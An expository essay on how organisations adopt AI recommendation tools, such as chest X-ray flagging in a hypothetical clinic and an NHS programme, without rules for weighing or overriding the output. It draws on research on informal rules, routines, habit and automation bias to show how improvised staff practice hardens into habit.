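# How organisations adopt AI recommendations without rules for using them, and how improvised practice becomes habit

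## What a decision rule for AI recommendations contains

An AI recommendation is an output that proposes a judgement or an action, which a person may accept or refuse. It can be a score for a loan applicant, a flag on a medical scan or a draft reply to a complaint. An organisation that adopts a tool that makes recommendations has to connect it to its existing software and teach staff to operate it. It also has to decide what staff do with a recommendation, especially when they think it is wrong. A decision rule states when staff see the recommendation, how much weight it has, and what happens if they disagree. If nobody sets a rule, staff still have to do something with the output. The terms used to describe what they do come from psychology, political science and the study of organisations.

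### A flag on the first morning

A hypothetical clinic installs a tool for reading chest X-rays. The tool draws a box around any spot that might be a tumour and gives it a score from 0 to 100. In two hours of training, the radiologists have learned how to open, enlarge and hide the box, and that the tool tends to mistake old scars for tumours. On the first morning, one of them reads an X-ray, judges it normal and is about to sign the report when a box appears over the upper left lung, with a score of 62.

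She can sign anyway. She can look again and change her mind, or call a colleague, or send the patient for a CT scan, which costs money and means more radiation. A good doctor could defend any of these. But she has no way of finding out which of them the clinic expects, because nobody at the clinic has decided. Somebody would have had to settle eight matters first:

1. Whether she judges before or after she sees the output. On this morning she happened to read first, because the server was slow. Had the box appeared at once, she might never have formed a view for it to contradict.
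2. What weight the output has. A flag could oblige her to look at the spot again and nothing more, or it could count as much as a second radiologist's opinion. The weight could also rise with the score. Which choice gives the most accurate diagnoses is partly a matter of arithmetic, but someone has to choose.
3. What happens when she disagrees. This includes the default, meaning what happens if she does nothing or whatever takes least effort. If the report goes out as "normal" unless she steps in, doing nothing rejects the flag. If the report goes out as "suspicious" unless she steps in, doing nothing accepts it.
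4. Who may override, that is, decide against the recommendation. The clinic may trust a senior radiologist to dismiss a flag and not a trainee on the night shift.
5. When a case goes to someone else. Escalation means passing a case on because the recommendation and the first judgement conflict, or because the stakes are high. It needs a named person who is actually there. "Ask a colleague" is not much help at three in the morning.
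6. What she records. If she files only the final report, nobody can tell later whether the tool changed her mind. For that the clinic needs her first reading, the flag and her reason for the final decision.
7. Who reviews the record, and how often. Suppose the acceptance rate, the share of recommendations that staff follow, turns out to be 98 per cent. The tool may be excellent, or the radiologists may have stopped looking, and only someone who pulls the cases and reads them again can find out which.
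8. When the clinic revises the rule. A software update or a missed tumour is an obvious occasion. A fixed date is useful too, since a rule can go stale without any incident to announce it.

A complete rule doesn't have to be strict. The clinic could let experienced radiologists use the flag however they like, provided they note their first reading and a colleague reviews a sample each month. This differs from having no rule because someone with authority chose to allow this discretion and will find out if it goes badly.

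Crawford and Ostrom's political science paper *A Grammar of Institutions* offers a useful way to check whether a sentence in a policy amounts to a rule. It breaks statements about conduct into five components: the people the statement applies to, whether they must, may or must not act, the action, the conditions, and the consequence of failing to comply, called the "or else". A rule has all five. For the clinic, one might read, "Radiologists on duty must get a second reading when they judge an X-ray normal and the score is above 50, or else the system holds the report back." Without the consequence, the statement is a norm. Without the "must" as well, it is a shared strategy, which describes what radiologists generally do.

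Rules and norms are harder to separate than this suggests. According to *The Grammar of Institutions* (2008), a later paper on the scheme, the "or else" is nearly all that distinguishes them, and some consequence can almost always be assumed. A decision rule for AI recommendations does not need a penalty, but it does need an action and a condition, and a lot of policy language has neither. For example, "Clinicians should take the output into account" gives a radiologist no way to decide what to do with a score of 62 before she signs her report.

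### Integration, training and decision rules

Adopting the tool involves integration, training and setting decision rules. Integration means connecting the tool to existing software, data and screens. It is finished when the box appears on the right patient's X-ray, in the program the radiologists already use, without much delay. Training is finished when the radiologists can operate the tool and know where it tends to fail. The clinic can check whether it has a decision rule by asking two radiologists separately what they do with a score of 62 on an X-ray they had judged normal. It has a rule if they describe the same procedure, or if both say that the choice is theirs and agree on what they must record.

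By these tests, the clinic in the example has completed integration and training but has not started on the decision rules. The system works and the staff are competent, so a project manager whose checklist covered only technical tests and attendance sheets could reasonably close the project on that first morning.

Even good training does not replace a decision rule. Our radiologist knows that the tool misreads old scars, so she has a reason to doubt this flag. But knowing more about the tool would not tell her whether she may sign on the strength of that doubt alone or needs a second reader, because that depends on what the clinic wants and what it is willing to pay for. Training and rules do overlap. A trainer who says "always look twice" has offered a decision rule, and if the clinic stands behind the remark, it has one. The slow server also had the effect of a rule, because it made her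 read the scan before she saw the tool's result, though no one intended this and a faster server would reverse the order.

Organisations often rely on the sentence "a human makes the final decision", which settles at most part of the fourth item on the list. It identifies who decides, but it doesn't specify how much weight to give the AI's output or how to handle disagreement, and it doesn't require a record. Suppose three radiologists work under it. One accepts every flag, another hides the boxes and never looks at them, and the third opens them only when she is already unsure. All three comply fully, yet the same X-ray could lead one to order a CT scan and another to send the patient home.

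Requiring a person to approve what an AI system puts out, an arrangement usually called "human-in-the-loop", may not secure human control. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that people who rely too heavily on an automated system lose some of their ability to control it meaningfully.

### Five explanations for the same behaviour

Suppose that six months later the clinic's radiologists order a CT scan after almost every flag. An observer cannot tell why from the orders alone. There are at least five possible explanations, and more than one may be true.

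Any instruction the medical director may have given would be a formal rule. Helmke and Levitsky (2003), in *Informal Institutions and Comparative Politics*, call rules formal when someone has set them out openly, through channels widely accepted as official.

A decision rule for AI recommendations can be informal, meaning that staff follow it and expect each other to, although nobody with authority has set it. Helmke and Levitsky describe informal rules as shared, usually unwritten, and created, passed on and enforced outside official channels. Enforcement distinguishes these rules from other regular behaviour. In an example they borrow from Daniel Brinks, men take off their hats in church because others would disapprove if they did not, whereas people take off their coats in restaurants because they are warm. Radiologists who each order an AI-recommended scan because that is the quickest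 way to clear the recommendation from the screen are not following an informal rule, but they would be if a newcomer who skipped the scan got a pointed question from colleagues.

Formal and informal rules can coexist and conflict. Argentina's constitution guaranteed Supreme Court judges their tenure, yet people widely expected incoming governments to pack the court, and Helmke found that the judges responded more regularly to that expectation than to the guarantee. When people ignore a written rule, that doesn't prove an informal one has replaced it, because they may follow no rule at all, each doing something different from one week to the next.

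Calling a practice a routine emphasises how several people's work fits together. *What Is Routine Dynamics?* (Feldman, Pentland and colleagues, 2021) uses the definition "a repetitive, recognizable pattern of interdependent actions, involving multiple actors". At the clinic, the radiographer takes the X-ray, the tool flags it, the radiologist requests a CT scan, and the booking clerk, who has started keeping slots free for flagged patients, fills one. Each person knows the pattern from their own role. The routine has a task and an order of steps, and its participants know it from earlier rounds. Managers commonly try to steer such routines with written procedures.

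Feldman and colleagues carefully distinguish those written procedures from the routine itself. One of their examples is Lucy Suchman's study of office staff who filed documents in triplicate. The procedure had seven clear steps, but the work soon became complicated, and the staff had to use their own judgement to make sure that, at the end, it would look as if they had followed the sequence. For the same reason, the clinic's records may not show what its staff actually did.

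Habit is a matter of individual psychology. *Psychology of Habit* (Wood and Rünger, 2016) describes habits as learned automatic responses with two defining features. Recurring cues in the surroundings set them off, and short-term changes in what the person wants do not much affect them. In a cinema experiment it cites, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the movies ate more of it than others did, even though it was stale and they disliked it. In a campus meeting room, people with the same habit left most of it uneaten. For the radiologist, the cue would be the box, and the response would be clicking "request CT" before she has thought about this particular patient.

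Habits can shape decisions, including a radiologist's decision to sign a report. In a study of travel choices that Wood and Rünger report, people with a strong habit of cycling or driving looked up less information before choosing, considered fewer alternatives and searched in ways that favoured their usual option. However, Gardner (2024) suggests in *What is habit and how can it be used* that forming a habit may be neither necessary nor sufficient to keep up a change in behaviour.

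Scholars dispute how far routines resemble habits. An older school, including James March and Herbert Simon, treated a routine as a fixed response to a known stimulus, more or less an organisational habit. Feldman and colleagues reject this view, arguing that people have to put effort into repeating a routine and adjust it as they go.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without adequately checking it against other evidence. The radiologist sees the box, takes it as sufficient and does not look hard at the lung underneath. The bias leads to two kinds of error. People act on a wrong recommendation (an error of commission), or they miss something because the tool did not flag it (an error of omission). A count of CT orders would catch only errors of commission. A radiologist who has stopped searching the parts of the image without boxes risks errors of omission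 every day.

Automation bias concerns how someone treats the evidence, so the acceptance rate alone cannot establish it. A radiologist who checks every flag carefully and agrees with each one is not biased. A radiologist who thinks a flag is wrong but orders the scan because her colleagues would object if she did not is following an informal rule, and may not be biased either.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the research, reports that the bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. This counts against relying on training, and it also raises doubts about decision rules, since they are a kind of instruction. A memo that urges radiologists to stay critical looks like the kind of instruction that fails. A rule under which the software hides the box until the radiologist has entered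 her own reading works differently, because it changes the order of the work and does not depend on her vigilance. Experiments are needed to find out whether it works any better.

### When the recommendation is a request to act

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks in several steps, such as changing files, sending messages or paying invoices. Many agents ask a person for permission before certain steps. Such a request is an AI recommendation, like the flag on the X-ray, because the agent proposes an action that the person can accept or refuse.

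Suppose a clinic uses an agent to manage its appointments, and the agent asks a clerk for permission to cancel forty follow-up visits that it has classed as duplicates. The clerk knows how to approve the request, but a decision rule should specify whether she has to open all forty records first, five of them, or none, and whether she may approve cancellations for another department. It should also specify whether the agent drops the task or looks for another way to do it if she refuses. If the software offers to approve all later requests of the same kind, the rule should specify whether she may accept that offer for the whole clinic.

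The clerk has less to go on than the radiologist, who had looked at the X-ray and formed her own view. The clerk has probably never thought about those forty visits before the request arrives, so she has nothing to compare it with unless a rule sends her to the records. "A human approves every action" is not a decision rule, and neither was its counterpart for the X-rays.

### The claim to be tested

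The claim about organisations that adopt such tools has three parts:

1. They often leave the decision rules out.
2. Practice then fills the gap, as staff, software defaults and work targets supply an answer that nobody with authority chose.
3. That practice resists later change.

Any of these claims could be true while the others are false, and each is easy to believe on too little evidence. The lack of a document does not show that there is no rule, since a head of department can set one at a morning meeting. Showing that practice has filled the gap requires evidence of a stable pattern that people share or that the software imposes. If every radiologist is still improvising, the gap remains open.

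Resistance to change is the hardest to establish, since a practice may continue only because nobody has tried to alter it. Some research also gives general reasons to doubt such resistance. Feldman and colleagues treat routines as a source of change as well as stability, and *Formal and informal institutions*, a paper on the meaning of those two terms, holds that informal institutions can sometimes change quickly, in some cases in response to legislation. But psychological research suggests that habits can resist change. In one experiment that Wood and Rünger describe, people whose attention was drawn to how they were deciding chose alternatives for a while, then returned to their habitual choice.

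## What adoption projects attend to, and why decision rules are left out

### How common the gap is

Good counts of organisations that use AI without decision rules are hard to find. The closest source is the consultancy McKinsey's regular survey of how companies use AI, which includes a few questions about who checks the output.

McKinsey's *The state of AI*, published in March 2025, reports a July 2024 survey of 1,491 people. Among those whose organisations used generative AI, which produces text, images or code, 27 per cent said that employees review all of its output before use, for example before a customer sees a chatbot's answer. About as many said that employees check a fifth of the output or less. An AI draft is a recommendation, so these answers show how differently organisations treat AI recommendations. They don't show which organisations have a rule, because employees may read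 everything without their company ever having discussed it. A company that has decided to check one marketing text in ten does have a rule of sorts, even though it checks far less.

The next edition, *The state of AI in 2025* (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025), included a more useful question. Among "high performers", 65 per cent said their organisations had "defined processes to determine how and when model outputs need human validation", against 23 per cent of everyone else. High performers are respondents who credit AI with at least 5 per cent of their organisation's operating profit and call the value they get from it significant. Only 109 of the 1,993 respondents were high performers (McKinsey's *AI at work but not at scale* also gives the total of 1,993), so the share across all respondents is roughly a quarter. Even that quarter may not have complete rules, because a process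 can set out when a person has to check an output without setting out what happens if that person disagrees with it.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) is based on a survey of 1,719 people conducted between 4 May and 8 June 2026. Nearly three-quarters of high performers said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, up from 55 per cent a year earlier. Only a quarter of the other respondents said the same. Redesigning a workflow means changing who does what and in which order, which is hard to do without deciding where the AI's recommendation comes in. But a firm can still cut a step and two jobs without telling the remaining staff when they may overrule the software.

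All of this is self-reported. One person, of any seniority, answers for a whole organisation, and someone in marketing may not know what the credit department has written down. McKinsey also sells advice on this kind of change, and Singla and colleagues note that the practices they tested match the firm's "Rewired" programme.

The link between defined processes and profit is a correlation. Singla and colleagues estimated how much each of 31 variables helps to tell high performers from the rest, allowing for overlap between the variables. This method cannot establish whether the process came before the profit. Companies that make money from AI can also afford people to write processes, and since respondents themselves estimate how much profit AI brings in, an enthusiast may report both a defined process and high profit. Chance is a smaller worry, because in a random sample of 109 people the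 margin of error on 65 per cent would be about nine points either way, and the gap between the groups is 42 points. The figures show that defined processes are far from universal, but do not establish that having one raises profit.

### Where the effort went in an NHS programme

A study of a programme in the English health service shows how project teams spent their time, which a survey cannot do. In 2023 NHS England, the service's national body, put £21 million into AI tools for reading chest X-rays and CT scans at 66 hospital trusts, grouped into regional networks. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025), in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, followed ten of the networks as they bought the tools and prepared to use them. The researchers held 51 interviews, observed 57 meetings and other sessions, and read 166 documents.

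The plan was to sign contracts in November 2023 and start using the tools in December. The three networks that the researchers studied most closely signed in March, May and September 2024. Of the 66 trusts, 24 were using the tools by November 2024 and 43 by June 2025.

Much of the delay came before installation. Each network convened a panel of radiologists, radiographers, IT staff and others to score between four and nine bids. *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026), a longer report on the same phase, found that quality counted for 40 to 80 per cent of the score and price for 20 to 50 per cent. Sixteen suppliers bid and two won. The losers asked for feedback, disputed decisions and raised legal challenges, and the networks spent a good deal of their weekly national meetings discussing how to respond.

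Then the technicians had to connect the tools. Trusts ran different image archives and reporting systems, so a network often had to repeat the integration in each trust. Integration was a central item in the project teams' risk registers. Each trust also had its own forms and committees for data protection and patient safety. Some committees met rarely, and many trusts would not or could not process a form in another trust's format.

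Kevin Herbert, one of the evaluators, says in Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026) that implementation costs were modest by the standards of a radiology department, but that trusts reported them in retrospect and left notable gaps, which makes it harder to say where the money went. Staffing was part of the cost, as trusts often put IT specialists, data managers or even clinicians in charge of the project, on top of their normal work or instead of it. In some places their inexperience delayed the launch.

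The programme did give its staff some instructions, however. At the training sessions the researchers watched, the suppliers' trainers told staff to complete their own assessment before opening the tool's report, and to let the human interpretation take precedence. This settled the order of work and a good part of the question of how much weight to give the tool, which is more than the hypothetical clinic had done. The trainers also showed staff how to record whether they agreed with the tool. Networks decided who could see the output. Seven gave it to radiographers as well as radiologists, and one gave it to all clinical staff, including nurse practitioners. One site realised that its system could not restrict the tool to individual users who had completed the training, and started a formal training log.

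The pathway that Ramsay and colleagues set out does not specify how to resolve a disagreement between the reader and the AI. The reader looks at the scan, decides, then checks the AI output and agrees or disagrees. If she disagrees, she should "follow local procedures for dealing with discrepancies". Some trusts may have had good procedures, but the pathway relies on somebody else having written them. The principle that the human reading takes precedence, like "a human makes the final decision", also leaves open what she has to do before she signs.

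The order of work was another weakness. Eight of the ten networks also used the tool to sort the queue by urgency, and one labelled scans "critical", "high" or "standard". A radiologist who opens a scan from the top of such a list can probably tell how the tool classified it before she forms her own view.

Some senior clinicians asked who would be accountable if a condition went undetected, and worried that AI would make decisions without them. Ramsay and colleagues found that the training did not address this. The delays prevented the researchers from observing daily use in this phase, so their evidence concerns what the trusts planned and taught. As a national programme with its own evaluators, it probably also prepared more carefully than most buyers of AI tools. The programme has since grown well beyond a trial. *Healing 'pilotitis'* (2026), an article by the consultancy KPMG in Civil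 Service World, reports that the tools are in 64 trusts and support one in three chest X-rays in England.

Evidence from other fields is thinner. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, interviewed 16 people in the United States to learn why professionals do or do not consult AI tools that their organisations already provide. The interviewees worked in journalism, law, medicine or the public sector, or had studied those fields closely. One interviewee from law described the scores that courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. A defence attorney could once cross-examine the probation officer who made such a prediction. Now the attorney gets a number and is left asking, "what am I supposed to do with that score?"

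Yu and colleagues also reviewed ten earlier papers on why organisations adopt AI. Problems with data came up in all ten, a lack of data governance and regulation in five, and wanting to save money or time in four. These factors affect whether an organisation buys a tool and can get it running, while the interviews by Yu and colleagues deal with whether staff open it. Neither covers what staff should do once they have opened it, so a manager who turned to this research for a checklist would have little prompting to ask about that.

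### Budgets and deadlines

The attention-based view of the firm, which the management scholar William Ocasio set out in 1997, offers an explanation that fits the NHS timetable well. It holds that what managers do depends on which issues they are attending to, and that this depends on the meetings, forms and procedures through which issues reach them. Managers attend to the contract because a supplier is waiting for a signature, and to integration because the tool doesn't work without it. A missing decision rule doesn't delay anything. The rule has no supplier or budget line, and the software will run on the first morning without it, so it can drop off the agenda even if nobody opposes it.

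The NHS programme's treatment of monitoring supports this. NHS England would not release funds until it had baseline data on each service's performance, and eight of the eleven networks submitted some, though most found it hard work. It did not make funding conditional on the ability to track a tool's effects afterwards. Chris Sherlaw-Johnson, another of the evaluators, told the Nuffield Trust that many trusts were poorly equipped to monitor impact, and that this had seemingly played no part in deciding which sites to fund.

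The instruction to read the scan first may fit the pattern, although it looks like an exception. Trusts could not go live without patient safety approval, and the governance paperwork included a hazard log and standard operating procedures for using the tool. The project therefore already had a place to record how staff would use the tool, and a committee that expected to see it. If Ocasio is right, the easiest way to get a decision rule written is to add a box for it to a document that the project already has to file.

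Inattention would be a poor explanation if organisations with plenty of time and a dedicated workflow manager left the rules out just as often. It would also fail wherever the minutes showed that a project team had discussed disagreement at length but written no rule, because that team would have chosen to leave it out.

### Professional discretion

The staff who will use the tool may prefer to have no rule. Eliot Freidson, a sociologist who studied medicine, argued that professions differ from other occupations in having control over their own work. A decision rule takes away some of that control. If a clinic requires a second reading whenever a radiologist dismisses a flag scored above 50, it is telling her that her own reading is no longer enough. Managers seldom know enough radiology to write such a rule alone, so they need the radiologists' help. The radiologists can decline by saying,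 often truthfully, that the right decision depends on the patient.

Several people interviewed by Yu and colleagues expressed similar views. One from medicine said that the best clinicians fit their decisions to the patient in front of them, regardless of the statistics. Another, from the public sector, called AI recommendations "just another piece of information". A third linked discretion to liability, saying that if they were liable for what happened to a patient, and paying for expensive insurance because of it, nobody should tell them what to do without also being prepared to take over the liability.

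However, professionals already work under many rules. One of the NHS networks introduced standard codes for X-ray reports, and when a radiologist enters the code for a high suspicion of cancer, the patient must have a CT scan within 72 hours. This rule is strict, but it applies only after the radiologist has reached her conclusion, so it binds the people who act on her report rather than her. Perhaps professionals resist only rules that constrain their judgement. If so, they should resist rules about how much weight to give an AI flag but accept rules about recording and review fairly readily. Their resistance would then not fully explain why a project has neither kind of rule.

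Comparing occupations would better test whether professional autonomy keeps decision rules out. Call-centre staff have little discretion to defend, so if the explanation is right, call centres should have clear rules for using AI recommendations. If their staff have as little guidance as radiologists, that would be strong evidence against the explanation.

### Vagueness as a truce

The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) that an organisation's routines also serve as a truce in conflicts between groups that want different things, such as managers and staff or two departments. Much of the truce is unwritten, and people hesitate to disturb it because they cannot be sure the next one will suit them as well.

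Nelson and Winter had existing routines in mind, but a new tool is introduced into a routine that already exists. In the NHS, the programme's sponsors wanted shorter queues and less pressure on staff, while some senior clinicians feared losing their say. Both could agree to the phrase "decision support". A manager can take it to mean fewer minutes per scan, while a radiologist can take it to mean that nothing important will change. A rule for when a reader may skip a second look would have shown them that they had agreed to different things. Such conflicts are common enough. Yu and colleagues heard about news companies that want more output from journalists who care about quality, and hospitals that might use AI to have each clinician see more patients in a day.

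The instruction to follow local procedures might also be a truce, worded so that dozens of self-governing trusts could accept it. Or a single national procedure for disagreements might have suited hardly any of them, because trusts differ in who reads the scans, and one sends a large number to outside contractors. One way to find out is to ask the groups to meet and draft the rule. If they finish in an afternoon, there was no truce to protect, but if they end up arguing about staffing levels, there probably was.

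### The legal value of "support"

In the United States, software makers have a legal reason to keep their products advisory. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, and so from the Food and Drug Administration's device rules. Among other conditions, health professionals must be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. A vendor that hopes to qualify will describe its product as support, and a hospital policy that obliged doctors to act on the output would be hard to reconcile with that description. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so it does not apply to an X-ray tool like the clinic's.

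Hospitals have their own motive for leaving out decision rules, and this one does apply to images. Suppose the clinic writes down that every dismissed flag above 50 needs a second reading, and a busy radiologist skips one. The patient's lawyer can then cite the clinic's own rule in court. Without the rule, the two sides would have to argue about what a reasonable radiologist does with a score of 62, which nobody really knows while the tool is new. But having no policy also carries a legal risk, since a lawyer can criticise the hospital for buying such a tool without one.

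It is also not settled who would pay. One person Yu and colleagues interviewed listed the parties clinicians wonder about, from the programmer to the health system to the doctor at the end of the process. Another said that although some vendors offer to cover law firms' losses from chatbot errors, the lawyer remains solely responsible to the client. An organisation has less reason to write a policy if the professional will be blamed regardless of what the policy says.

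The English programme shows how the "support" label can affect what patients are told. Two networks had no plans to tell patients that AI would process their scans. They had no formal duty to do so, and Ramsay and colleagues report that part of the reasoning was a stipulation that the tools should not influence clinical decisions. Taken literally, this stipulation is strange, because a tool that never influences a decision can still sort the queue but cannot catch a tumour that the radiologist missed, which would require changing her mind.

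Legal caution cannot explain the whole gap. McKinsey's 2024 fieldwork found that organisations varied widely in how much generative AI output they checked, and that output included marketing images, for which malpractice is hardly a concern. If anything, exposure to liability seems to go with more checking, since respondents in legal, business and other professional services were much more likely than others to say that employees review everything. Some legislators have also written decision rules into law.

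### Rules that nobody can write yet

The missing decision rule may be an oversight or an evasion, but it may also be sensible, because some of what a rule has to contain becomes clear only once people are using the recommendations.

*Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (Li and Zhao, 2026) makes this argument in detail about the rules that organisations give to AI systems, and it extends easily to the rules they give to staff. One of its examples is a customer-service policy: when a customer is upset, empathise before you discuss a solution. The policy works until a customer wants to know how much money she will get back and grows angrier with each expression of sympathy. Her case shows that the kind of help a customer needs matters as well as her mood. Whoever wrote the policy had to learn this from a case that went wrong. Thinking harder about the policy would not have revealed it, because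 even the policy's logical opposite, which concerns customers who are not upset, mentions only mood.

Li and Zhao distinguish between failures that a rule's existing variables can explain and failures that they cannot. Moving a threshold is enough to fix the first kind, but the second requires a new variable. Someone drafting a rule in advance can guess a threshold and adjust it later. Preparing for a missing variable is much harder, because nothing in the rule shows that it is missing. Even a long run without trouble does not prove that the rule includes every variable it needs, since the case that would expose the omission may not have occurred yet.

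Suppose the clinic had decided, before it started using the tool, that dismissing a flag above 50 requires a second reading. Within a month, the radiologists notice that most of the wasted second readings come from X-rays taken at the bedside, where the patient is lying down and the tool flags harmless shadows. The rule should have accounted for how the X-ray was taken, but nobody at the clinic had any reason to think of that until the tool was in use there.

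The number 50 would also have been a guess, because how much weight a flag deserves depends on the patients. A tool might flag 90 per cent of scans with a tumour and, wrongly, 10 per cent of scans without one. If one patient in ten has a tumour, 1,000 scans produce 90 correct flags and 90 false ones, so a flag is right half the time. If one patient in a hundred has a tumour, 1,000 scans produce 9 correct flags and 99 false ones, so a flag is right about one time in twelve. The NHS networks bought from the same two suppliers, but some used the tools on patients referred by family doctors and others on patients from emergency departments or specialist hospitals, so a weight that made sense in one network could be badly wrong in another.

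Research on work also supports this argument. Li and Zhao cite Julian Orr's study of photocopier technicians, who diagnosed difficult faults by improvising and by swapping stories about cases that the official documentation did not cover. They also cite John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who found that actual work can differ fundamentally from what the manual describes, and that much of an organisation's learning happens where the two differ. A rule introduced too early may miss this knowledge, and staff who follow it faithfully will have fewer chances to acquire any.

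A careful manager could therefore delay writing rules on purpose. It is hard to say she would be wrong to wait before deciding how much weight to give a flag or which cases to escalate. The argument for waiting is much weaker for the rest of the clinic's list. The clinic doesn't need six months of experience to decide that radiologists read the scan first and note their first reading, or that a named person reviews the disagreements every quarter. The NHS networks settled the order of reading before the tools went live, and some clinical trials have specified in advance what staff do with a recommendation. Following these rules would also help the clinic learn how to write the others. If staff don't record which flags they dismissed and why, then after six months two people on the early shift will still only suspect that there is a problem with bedside X-rays.

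An organisation can also get some of the experience beforehand. Several NHS trusts first ran their tools in "shadow mode", processing scans without using the results in clinical decisions. A clinic can learn from such a trial how often the tool raises a flag and which images it gets wrong, but not how radiologists will behave once the box is on their screens.

Even an early rule can specify which cases it leaves undecided. Li and Zhao object to instructions such as "complex cases go to a human", which don't define "complex". They prefer a rule that names the missing fact: pass the case on when you cannot reliably tell what the customer needs. The clinic's radiologists already know from their training that the tool mistakes old scars for tumours. "Get a second reading if you cannot tell whether the shadow is a scar" would have been a usable rule on the first morning, even without a threshold.

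The radiologist has no instruction about her score of 62 that morning, whether the clinic has postponed the rule or never considered one. The two cases differ in what else the clinic has set up. A clinic that has postponed the rule can show a provisional instruction to its radiologists, even if this is only to use their judgement and write down what they did. It can also show the resulting record and a date on which somebody with the authority to set the rule will read it. A clinic that says it is too early to decide but has none of these has not really postponed anything. Another test is whether the number of rules grows over time. If organisations hold back because they don't yet know enough, they should write more rules as their tools get older, so one that has no more rules in the fifth year than on the first day was not waiting to learn.

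The clinic's plan to wait depends on radiologists admitting that they dismissed flags they should have heeded, but Li and Zhao warn that permanent records tracing failures to named people can make staff less candid about them. They also point to research finding that front-line staff work around recurring problems to get the day's work done, so the problems never reach anyone who could change the rule.

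## How staff work out their own rules

The clinic's radiologists have to sign reports even if it hasn't yet written a rule for using the tool. The first to disagree with the tool's recommendation has to decide how to handle it, and others may well copy her.

### From one disagreement to a house rule

Suppose the radiologist with the score of 62 looks at the spot again and still thinks it is an old scar. Before signing, she shows the X-ray to the colleague in the next room, as she does with any image she isn't sure about. He agrees with her, and she signs it as normal. He mentions the case at lunch. A few days later someone else gets a flag with a score in the sixties and also takes it next door. By spring most of the department does this with flags above 60 and dismisses lower ones without a second opinion. A trainee who starts in September hears about it on her first day and assumes it is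 clinic policy.

Nobody chose 60. It stuck because the first case that anyone talked about happened to have a score of 62.

This practice developed in five steps: a disagreement arose, someone improvised a response, colleagues heard about it, staff repeated it, and someone taught it to a newcomer. Researchers have studied most of these steps, but usually one at a time and often in groups that had no AI tool.

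People who improvise usually draw on past experience. In a 1985 study of how norms emerge in new decision-making groups, Kenneth Bettenhausen and Keith Murnighan argued that members fall back on what they have done in situations that look similar. If they all see the situation alike, the borrowed behaviour can become the group's norm with hardly any discussion; otherwise they have to negotiate.

A colleague's second opinion is a poor model for a radiologist using an AI tool, although it is the obvious one. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) point out in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* that doctors ask for a colleague's view only when they are particularly unsure, whereas the tools in their study gave an opinion on every case. Radiologists also cannot question a tool as they would a colleague, so even long practice with second opinions does not prepare them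 for using one.

Hearing what colleagues do matters because departing from it feels risky. In *Would I regret being different?*, Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) asked people in the United Kingdom to imagine being new at a consulting firm and writing a market analysis with help from either a senior analyst or an AI tool such as ChatGPT. The scenario specified which of the two their colleagues (or, in other versions, their superior) usually asked, and which one they had picked. Then the client complained about the report. Participants reported more regret if they had gone against the usual practice. They also regretted using AI more than asking the analyst, but this difference shrank when using AI was the usual practice. The researchers had expected a superior's example to matter more than colleagues' example, but found no significant difference.

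A radiologist who dismisses a flag alone, when everyone else takes such flags next door, could therefore expect to feel worse about a missed tumour than if she had followed the usual practice and missed it. The experiment is only indirect evidence that people imitate each other, since the participants made no choices and the regret was imaginary. But one participant, explaining the regret, mentioned having gone against "standard company procedure", although the story included no procedure, only what team members usually did.

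A team can settle into a routine very early. Gersick (1988), in *Time and Transition in Work Teams*, followed eight project teams through all their meetings, including a bank team designing a new account and hospital administrators planning a retreat. Each team had a distinctive approach as soon as it started work, rather than exploring its options first as the standard theories predicted. It kept that approach for half the time available, whether the project lasted a week or several months. Halfway to the deadline, each team dropped its old ways, got back in touch with its supervisors and settled on a new approach that lasted to the end.

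Gersick studied only eight teams and intended the study to generate a theory rather than test one. Each team also had one product to make, whereas a radiology department handles a stream of similar cases. If the finding applies to the clinic at all, the first part of it is the greater concern, because the clinic's tool comes with no deadline and so has no halfway point.

Newcomers then learn the practice without learning how it began. In the hospital that Lebovitz and colleagues studied, radiologists taught students and residents as they worked, thinking aloud and quizzing them about what a sign might mean. The published examples of this teaching are about reading images, not using the AI tools. But a trainee who watches a senior radiologist click past the tool's results every few minutes also learns how to treat the tool.

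### Three departments in one hospital

If practices grow from such small beginnings, places with the same equipment should end up using it differently. In the doctoral dissertation *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence*, Waardenburg (2021) recalls that organisational scholars were surprised to find this, and cites a 1986 study by Stephen Barley among others. Barley compared the radiology departments of two hospitals that had installed identical CT scanners. In both, the scanner unsettled relations between the radiologists and the technologists who operated it, but the departments ended up organised differently, partly because of who already knew how to work with the scanner when it arrived. In one, the technologists came to run much of the scanning themselves, while in the other the radiologists kept giving the orders for longer.

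In a comparable study of AI tools, Lebovitz and colleagues spent ten months from January 2019, and over 500 hours, in three radiology departments of a large American teaching hospital. They watched 40 radiologists and recorded more than 1,000 diagnoses, some made with AI and some without. One department looked for lung cancer on CT scans, another looked for breast cancer on mammograms, and the third used hand X-rays to judge whether children's bones were as mature as they should be for their age. Each department had its own AI tool, and none of the tools gave reasons for its results.

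Regulators' guidelines had settled the first matter on the clinic's list for two of the departments, where radiologists opened the results of the lung and breast tools only after forming their own judgement. The bone-age radiologists worked in the same order, although their tool had already entered its answer in the draft report on the next screen.

In all three departments, the tool's results differed from the radiologist's judgement in most of the cases the researchers watched. In the lung and breast departments, the most common difference was that the tool marked an area the radiologist had not picked out.

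The lung radiologists investigated the circles that the tool drew around what it classed as nodules, small spots that may be cancerous. When it circled one they had not reported, they zoomed in on the area, scrolled through neighbouring slices of the scan, changed the contrast and looked at the patient's older scans. One radiologist who saw three unexpected circles rejected one and added the other two to his findings. His colleagues regularly changed their views in the same way. They also came to rely on having the results. When these failed to load one afternoon, a radiologist messaged the technician, then phoned, then started on another case while she waited. She eventually, and reluctantly, wrote her report without the tool.

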